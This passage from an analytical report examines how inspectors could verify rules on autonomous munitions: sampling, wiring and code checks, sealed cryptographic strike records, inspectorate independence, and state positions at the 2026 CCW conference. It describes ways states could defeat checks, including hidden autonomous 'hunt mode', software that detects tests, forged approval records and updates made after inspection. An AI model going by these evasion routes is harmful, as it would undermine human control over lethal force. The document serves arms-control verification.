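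Inspectors also have to draw the sample from the whole list. Suppose the state keeps 100 munitions at each of five bases, and all 25 violations are at one of them. Inspectors who pick one base at random and open all 100 munitions there would have only a 20% chance of finding a violation.

These figures assume that inspectors will always recognise hunt mode when they open a munition that has it. If the examination detects hunt mode only half the time, inspectors need to examine about twice as many munitions. If the state has hidden hunt mode so that the examination always misses it, inspectors will not find it even if they open all 500 munitions.

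### Examining hardware and software under managed access

Under managed access, the host can keep most of the munition secret while inspectors check whether anything except an operator's approval can make it attack.

Inspectors could start with the hardware. CSET suggests looking for AI chips as a rough first check, but the munition needs one in either mode, so inspectors would learn more from the wiring. If nothing connects the chip to the firing circuit, directly or through another part, the AI cannot fire. An undeclared chip or an extra wire would be a reason to look further.

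Where the two parts have to communicate, CSET proposes dividing the weapon into a "verification zone", which inspectors may examine, and a "quarantine zone", which they may not. Inspectors assume that anything in the quarantine zone could be under AI control, and a "checkpoint" between the zones filters instructions. In the munition, the recognition network would be in the quarantine zone and the firing controls in the verification zone. The checkpoint would let the network send a tank's position but not an order to fire. Inspectors would read the checkpoint's code, which could be short and fairly simple, and trace every route by which an order to fire could reach the firing controls.

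The control station should sign each approval with a private key that never leaves it, and the munition should hold only the matching public key, which lets it check a signature but not create one. If the operator and the munition shared one secret key, hidden software in the munition could use it to forge an approval. With separate keys, a cheat would have to add a program to the control station that approves every target automatically, so inspectors must examine the station too. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that the weapon require two physical keys to work, one carried by the operator and one by the commander.

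Inspectors can also test how the munition behaves. They could remove the warhead, show the camera a recording of a tank and withhold approval to attack. The munition fails if it tries to attack anyway, but a pass is less conclusive, because hunt mode might need a code to activate it or might stay off when the software detects a test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them, until American regulators exposed it in 2015.

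Some questions may require access to the secret software. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, preferably in a third country, where nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree. Either side could wipe or destroy the data centre's memory in an emergency. A program approved by both sides could examine the munition's full code and release only its result. But they designed this for AI in data centres and acknowledge that it has security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

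Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful about examining AI itself. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They argue that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on all sides would accept, and that the methods for interpreting neural networks are not mature enough to provide one. This is a good reason to concentrate on the firing controls, since inspectors who know that the network cannot fire the weapon do not need to understand how it recognises a tank.

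CSET suggests monitoring the faint radio emissions from a weapon's computer between inspection visits. A sensor would learn the normal pattern and report changes, without reading the code. In research on a similar idea, sensors detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and jammers also change the pattern, which could cause false alarms. If each of 500 munitions had even a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, there would be about five false alarms a day. Armies would also worry about a sensor inside a weapon sending data to foreigners.

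### The sealed record of one strike

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards instead of trying to certify weapons beforehand. If an operator approved an attack on a tank, for example, the state would lodge a digital fingerprint of its record of the attack, and would open the record only if somebody later asked for it. The inspectorate would not watch the attack or receive any video.

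1. The control station saves what the operator saw, the orders, the identities of the operator and commander, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. A "glass box", whose hardware and software everyone may examine, calculates the record's fingerprint and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the result a "use of force identifier".
3. The station sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact. A munition that destroys itself cannot keep a box, so Altmann would have it send its own data back before impact, and the station would fingerprint that as well.
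4. The inspectorate collects the identifiers during visits or over a secure connection. The state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectorate asks for the record of 3 May, calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the one it already holds.

If the two fingerprints match, nobody has edited the record since the box fingerprinted it. Changing the approval time from 14:10 to 14:09, or removing one frame of video, would make them differ. A mismatch does not show what changed or why, but the state would have to explain it.

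A match between a record and its fingerprint does not prove that the record is true. The state could film an actor at the controls while the munition chose its own target, then lodge a fingerprint of the false record. But it would have to prepare the forgery before the box sealed the record, and do so for every strike that inspectors might later ask about, which is much harder than inventing an explanation after a complaint. Even a truthful video may show an operator pressing a button without having studied the picture.

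A match also does not prove that the set of records is complete, because the state may never have recorded some strikes. Each identifier could include the fingerprint of the one before it, so that deleting one would break the chain. This would not reveal a strike from an unregistered control station, but inspectors could compare the number of identifiers with the number of munitions left in stock. If the state declared 500 munitions, has 380 left and has lodged 112 identifiers, eight munitions are unaccounted for. They may have crashed or burned in storage, and the state should be able to show where.

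An enemy who stole the list of fingerprints could learn how many attacks the state made and when, because each entry carries a time. This is a little more than Gubrud and Altmann suggest when they say that a stolen list would contain nothing but gibberish. If a record were only a short text, an enemy could also guess its contents, calculate the fingerprint of each guess and look for a match. Adding a long random number to every record would prevent this. The state could hide the number of attacks by lodging one combined fingerprint a day, but it could then change the records until the end of that day.

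*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the state approve a mission plan and register it cryptographically before launch. The device would send back its records when it regained contact. For a munition, the registered plan could show what limits the commander had set, which a video of the operator cannot. The article's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, so nobody has shown how well the process would work under jamming.

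### Answering a challenge

Inspectors need either a reason to open a particular record or a rule that lets them open some records without one. Altmann lists two signs of possible cheating: weapons that react faster than people could, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than its operators could control. Witnesses, online videos and wreckage could also support a complaint.

He would also open records at random. Random checks have a political advantage because they involve no accusation, whereas members of the chemical weapons treaty have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores how intensively a treaty verifies compliance using six features, including automatic triggers, how much inspectors can see and how independent they are. An inspectorate might open 5% of each member's records every year, plus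 any that a member challenged. Harack and colleagues suggest a similar check for AI in data centres, in which inspectors choose what to examine only after the owner has committed to its records.

Suppose a neighbour says that a munition attacked a tractor on 3 May without approval. The inspectorate could proceed as follows:

1. It tells the state the time and place of the alleged attack and orders it to preserve the unit's logs.
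2. The state lodges a fingerprint of those logs within an hour. This reveals nothing about their contents, so secrecy is no excuse for delay.
3. Inspectors collect wreckage and interview witnesses, if they can reach the site safely.
4. The state opens the record of the strike, at once or after an agreed delay.
5. Inspectors compare the record with the wreckage and visit the unit to examine its remaining munitions.

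The one-hour rule works for logs because the inspectorate does not know what they should contain. It would not work for munitions, because the state already knows the fingerprint of the approved software and could send it immediately, then remove hunt mode before the inspectors arrived. The inspectorate therefore needs people close enough to seal the munitions quickly.

Altmann thinks the delay before opening a record could be months, but probably not much more than a year. The delay protects current tactics, but a forbidden weapon could be used for most of a year before anyone proved the violation. The treaty could allow a long delay for random checks and a much shorter one when civilians have died. If the state refuses to open the record, inspectors should report the refusal but not treat it as proof that the attack was autonomous.

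### Reporting the result

Inspectors should avoid declaring a state "compliant", because they will have seen only part of its forces. In a careful report, they would state that they examined 56 of 500 declared munitions and found hunt mode in none. They would add that if 25 or more of the 500 had hunt mode in a form the examination could detect, they had at least a 95% chance of finding one. They would also list what the host did not let them examine.

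An inspection must also protect innocent states from false accusations. If the examination wrongly flags 1% of clean munitions, a sample of 56 clean ones has a 43% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A second team using a different method should therefore confirm a finding before the inspectorate accuses anyone.

The inspected state should see a draft of the report so that it can correct errors and ask for military secrets to be removed. But it should not be able to change the conclusion or delay publication indefinitely. Members could receive the full report and the public a shorter version with the same conclusion. If the inspectors disagree, publishing the minority's reasons would make it harder for a powerful member to press for a convenient result.

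### What would make the inspectors independent

Harack and colleagues identify three ways to organise inspections. An international body or another state can inspect directly, national regulators can inspect while outsiders check the regulators, or states can send teams of experts to inspect one another. Governments would probably find national regulators easiest to accept, because fewer secrets would leave the country. But if the US Defense Department certified its own munitions, an outsider would have to trust the organisation under inspection. Wan and colleagues likewise count compliance as verified only when an independent body with access rights can confirm what a state reports.

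States have mostly preferred to inspect each other. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification arrangements in 31 arms control agreements. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 arrangements in two-state agreements and in 53% of those in agreements among more states, where treaty bodies or other outside organisations handled the rest.

Institutions carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the data. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that states prefer an institution to handle an accusation. Institutions also tended to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other looked more closely at individual items. An inspectorate for autonomous weapons needs both broad access and close examination, so it might lead the visit and let a technician from a rival state watch the examination.

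Independence would also depend on some practical arrangements:

- **Appointment.** Members could elect the director for one fixed term, so that the director does not need anyone's support for re-election. A host could reject a few inspectors each year but not choose the team.
- **Funding.** Members should pay in advance, and the inspectorate should keep a reserve, so that one member's arrears cannot threaten its work as they have threatened the OPCW's.
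- **Expertise.** The inspectorate needs its own engineers, lawyers and former weapon operators, as well as its own equipment. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control, but many of those with relevant experience work for companies that sell to armed forces. They should have to wait before inspecting a former employer's products.
- **Access.** The right to enter should come from the treaty and not from fresh permission for each visit.
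- **Publication.** The director should decide when a report is ready, within a time limit in the treaty.

Some of this could begin without a treaty. In *Verification Without a Treaty*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Patton and Podvig (2025) propose "demonstrative verification", in which a state tries to prove its own compliance to the world. The state would publish a detailed protocol, rely on open data and perhaps invite independent observers. The report discusses nuclear weapons and space, not AI, but a munition's owner could use the same approach by inviting observers to pick 56 munitions from its list. This would be weaker than a treaty inspection, because the owner could withdraw the invitation whenever it had something to hide. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could also hold the fingerprints of strike records before a treaty exists. The intermediary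 could then confirm that nobody had altered a record the state chose to release.

### Espionage, quick changes, hidden stocks and cost

The risk of espionage is the hardest objection to answer. As Lamberth and Scharre acknowledge, proof of compliance can also show an enemy where a force is weak. According to War on the Rocks, greater assurance may expose more information, while limiting that exposure leaves more doubt. Closed zones and delayed records reduce the risk but do not remove it, because anyone who handles 56 munitions will learn something about their cameras and radios. A state has to decide whether that would harm it more than not knowing what its rivals have built.

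A military could also change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors leave. Regular visits cannot prevent this, but strike records can make it risky to use the changed weapon. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that tamper-resistant chips in military systems could provide stronger assurance. A chip that enforces the rules could guarantee a weapon's future behaviour, whereas one that only checks the software shows what the weapon is doing now, and its owner could end the checks at any time. The idea is still speculative, and few armies would accept a chip they could not override if they were losing a war.

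Gubrud and Altmann also reply that an effective autonomous weapon needs extensive testing, and that large tests are difficult to hide. This argument is more persuasive for a swarm designed to attack warships than for the munition, whose developers could do much of the work in simulation. The reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar involved only ten drones, and the public did not hear about it for two years.

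Sampling cannot reveal munitions that a state never declared. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose combining strike records with routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store autonomous weapons. They expect national intelligence to reveal any secret programme large enough to be a strategic threat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspections of military production sites could be feasible in two to four years, with political will and privacy as the main obstacles. However, that estimate applies to especially powerful new weapons. Finding a small workshop that assembles cheap drones would be much harder, and a few hundred hidden munitions could easily escape notice.

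Altmann considers the cost of sealed records negligible compared with the cost of developing the weapons, since armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. That is probably right for a large drone, but a glass box would be as hard to afford on a cheap drone as a coded lock. Inspectors' time is also expensive. If a team needs half a day for each munition, 56 munitions take 28 working days and 225 take 112.5. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise describes physical inspection of data centres as possible now but labour-intensive, and notes that it cannot provide continuous monitoring.

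### Which rules are easiest to verify

The following ranking runs from easiest to hardest. It is a judgement based on the methods above, since nobody has tested them on real weapons.

| Rule | Main check | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep no more than a certain number of armed drones at declared bases | Counting | Undeclared stocks |
| 2. Lodge a fingerprint for every strike | Comparing fingerprints with munitions used | Strikes with undeclared munitions |
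| 3. Keep AI physically unable to fire the weapon | Opening a random sample and tracing the wiring | Parts that the owner adds later |
| 4. Have a person approve each attack | Opening sealed records at random or after a challenge | A false record made at the time |
| 5. Keep no software that can choose and attack targets | Examining code and comparing fingerprints | Well-hidden code, or an update after the visit |
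| 6. Make sure the operator exercises real judgement | Reviewing the time, information and refusals behind each decision | Careless approval that looks careful |
| 7. Do no research on such software | Intelligence and informants | Almost any small team with computers |

The rules that are easiest to verify are not the ones that protect people the most. A state could obey the first two rules while its munitions hunted for targets by themselves. The third and fourth work better together, because one makes a violation slow to prepare and the other makes it risky to use. Two friendly states could also test these two rules in a trial by hiding this hunt mode in a few of their own munitions and counting how many the inspectors found.

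## Whether states will accept inspection

Foreign inspectors can examine a weapon only if its owner's government lets them in. In November 2026 the 128 members of the CCW met in Geneva to decide what to do next about autonomous weapons. They could not agree to negotiate binding rules, and no account of the meeting mentions a proposal for inspection.

### What the Review Conference decided

At the CCW's seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November, members told an expert group open to all of them to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the final document, the group will specify how the law of war applies to these weapons, propose measures that help states apply it, and consider whether the law needs developing. It will report in 2028.

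The members did not decide whether the instrument will be binding. The group is to recommend a legal form in its report, including whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol. The recommendation requires consensus, so any member can block it.

| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
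| Proposal by seven states | A binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | A binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The new mandate is still some progress, because it asks for an instrument, while the previous one asked only for "elements" of one. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

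Twenty days of meetings is very little time to write inspection rules. Negotiators spent more than a decade on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and many governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants before the text was finished. But the new mandate does not rule out inspection, and a government could propose declarations or visits as measures to help states apply the law.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

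*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft's wording changed through the last night. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. On Friday afternoon the draft called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", which later became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. it still included the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 neither was in the text.

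A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can lead to a treaty. The UN General Assembly used the word in 2019 to start work on a cybercrime treaty, in a resolution that Russia itself sponsored, and states adopted the treaty five years later. The more serious loss is that the new mandate does not commit members to a binding result or to banning anything.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union. Jurist and Løvold blame the United States as well. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that names only the United States among the opponents. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The final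 document records that members never adopted an agenda but does not name the objectors.

These accounts are compatible. When one refusal is enough to block a treaty, a government that dislikes it can keep quiet and let another refuse. Russia's objections on the last night are the best documented, but the others might still have refused a treaty if Russia had dropped them.

A recorded vote is better evidence. On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on CCW members to move towards negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

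Support for negotiations within the CCW has also grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. During the conference, the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" one, which is a broader category.

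### What the expert group's text contains

The new instrument will build on elements that the expert group adopted in September 2026 and the conference endorsed. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), details the approach. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, such as those that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also restricts how states may use other autonomous weapons.

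| Subject | The draft of December 2025 | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", through a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon | Control "is needed"; states "should" take the measures |
| Legal review | Review new weapons, and changes that significantly affect how they find and attack targets | "Should" |
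| Testing | Test in realistic conditions, so that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can and cannot do | "Should" |
| Accountability | Keep people responsible, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law | "Must" |

Each of these duties falls on the state that owns the weapon. The draft contains no clause on verification or inspection and does not require states to report to other states. Even the strongest duty, on accountability, calls for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. If the imaginary munition destroyed a tractor, the army that launched it could investigate itself and would not have to share the findings.

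The version adopted in September was weaker in some respects. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The text no longer mentioned design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something, was probably the greatest loss for a future inspector, because it could have become a duty to keep records. 日本時事新聞 reports that a ban on unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC had wanted, was also left out despite wide support.

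The definition is more useful to an inspector. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes how states had argued over its verbs. Several wanted to cover any weapon that can "select and engage" a target without human intervention, while a few insisted on adding "identify", which the December draft includes. The extra word could narrow the definition a great deal. If command software identified a tank and passed the target to a drone, the drone's owner could argue that the drone was not covered because it had not identified anything.

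But on the last day of the September session, the group's chair put on record that the group understood its definition to depend on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its purpose or main function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, a munition with a hidden hunt mode would seem to count as autonomous whatever its owner intended, whereas under Directive 3000.09 the classification depends partly on intentions. The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" can be a particular formation but not a whole class, which matches the directive.

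### What each side wants

The seven states that proposed a protocol were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The seven states' reported proposals cover the legal form and the timetable, but not inspectors. Leaving inspection out may be a sensible tactic, since asking for it now would give opponents another reason to refuse.

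The United States argued in a 4 November paper that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changes and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Its proposal relies on national measures.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. This position leaves almost no room for inspection, because inspectors need a common standard to judge weapons against. Israel has also argued for years that existing law is enough. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, has called a binding treaty premature, and wants the discussion to stay in the CCW. Neither Israel nor India has asked for international inspectors.

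Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2 drone, came closest to rejecting inspection outright. Before joining the consensus in September, it stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". It also said the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

China's position is less clear. It told the preparatory meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW by consensus, and in a 2022 paper it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. The unacceptable category is about as narrow as China's 2018 definition, since it covers only weapons that nobody can stop after launch. A state that accepted a ban on such weapons would give up almost nothing, since few commanders would want them. It could also show compliance by demonstrating an off switch, but inspectors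 couldn't learn from that whether the munition chooses its own targets.

Some governments are in between. In October France and Germany joined about 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which cites the Guardian. But at the conference France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument". Japan said in 2024 that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding ones, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part. Japan has good reason to worry about who joins, because if it accepted inspection and China, Russia and North Korea did not, inspectors would learn about Japan's drones but not its neighbours'.

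The ICRC (2026) wants states to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027. The additions it proposes to the expert group's text include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but not an inspectorate. Campaign groups went a little further in their 2019 outline treaty, which listed verification and compliance among the subjects to cover but didn't explain how inspectors would do the work.

Even the strongest supporters of new rules have concentrated on what the rules should be. Their opponents also focus on the content of the rules, mainly arguing that existing law is enough. Even if they are right, other states still need some way to tell whether an army is following that law. A government could reject every new prohibition and still agree to show inspectors its approval records. Inspection also doesn't need a treaty, as the Vienna Document shows.

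### Declarations and summits

In 2023 the United States launched its own alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 states have endorsed. They agree to carry out legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their lives and make sure people can switch them off if they behave unexpectedly. China, Russia and India have not endorsed it.

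These are good practices, and a small army without a policy could use the declaration as a first draft of one. But the declaration is not binding, and endorsers do not have to report on what they have done. Two states with very different standards could both say they follow it.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar documents. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. The United States and China both supported the 2023 call to action, but China did not endorse the 2024 document. The 2026 document encouraged states to share information about their national oversight where security allowed. Only about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

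The summits include companies and researchers as well as diplomats, so they are a useful place to compare methods. But the two largest military powers will not endorse even a voluntary summit text about sharing information, so they are unlikely to let foreigners inspect their software soon.

The December draft in the CCW also encourages states to exchange their practices on legal review, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Lawyers from several governments could do this without discussing a real weapon, by each reviewing the imaginary munition and comparing the test results they would require before allowing its use near farms. That would help the many states that seldom carry out legal reviews, and it could expose weak procedures. It would not show whether a ministry follows its own procedure when a general wants a weapon quickly.

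### Hotlines and advance notice

Some measures could prevent a battle between machines even if neither side reveals how its weapons work. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships. It set rules for ships operating close together and led to regular meetings between naval officers. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

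A hotline could prevent a battle like the imaginary one between two navies' unmanned boats. One navy could report that its boat was drifting over the boundary, and the other could switch off its jammers before the shooting started. The call would have to come within minutes, and each navy would need an officer with the authority to act on it.

Crisis calls also work only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Advance notice is more dependable because it does not rely on anyone answering a call in a crisis. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, even in years when they were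 close to war.

A notice about autonomous boats could give the dates and area of their patrol, a contact who can recall them, and a warning that they may respond automatically to jamming. An opponent would learn something from this, but perhaps less than from watching the boats for a week. The notice could be false, but it is meant to prevent a mistake that both sides want to avoid, so it needs much less verification than a ban that one side might gain from breaking.

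### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold argues that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Governments have done this twice before, after CCW talks produced results that many of them considered too weak. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to write a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and they signed one 14 months later. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions in February 2007, and states signed that treaty in December 2008.

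Both treaties rely mainly on annual reports by their members. Members of the landmine treaty can also vote to send up to nine experts on a fact-finding mission of up to 14 days, but they have never done so. A network of campaign groups has instead published its own monitoring reports every year since 1999. Even so, members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the treaty made the weapon less acceptable to some governments that never joined.

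The landmine treaty is an encouraging precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but only up to a point. A state can blow up its landmines in front of witnesses, and mines that have been laid may stay in the ground for decades. Reporters and deminers can find them without permission to enter a base. They would find it much harder to tell which mode a destroyed munition was in. A treaty that copied the landmine rules would therefore depend on outside monitors who could see far less.

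The landmine and cluster-munition treaties also show that support can weaken under threat. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Russia. Governments under similar pressure might leave a treaty on autonomous weapons too, especially if jamming had made remotely piloted drones useless.

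States can also get around a veto by going to the General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the end of a UN conference. The treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The 163 votes of October 2026 suggest that a treaty on autonomous weapons could also win a large majority, though some governments that voted to encourage talks in the CCW might not support a rival process.

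A vote cannot make a government join a treaty. The states most likely to accept one outside the CCW include many with no autonomous weapons, and inspecting them would reveal little. Most of the powers that matter take part in the CCW, but each can refuse to agree. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, says in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

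States negotiating a treaty outside the CCW could at least include inspection in it, because opponents of inspection could not veto the text. They could begin by requiring members that already make or buy armed drones to let one another inspect a sample of those drones. The inspectors would gain experience with real weapons, and a larger power that later wanted to prove its restraint could use a tested procedure.
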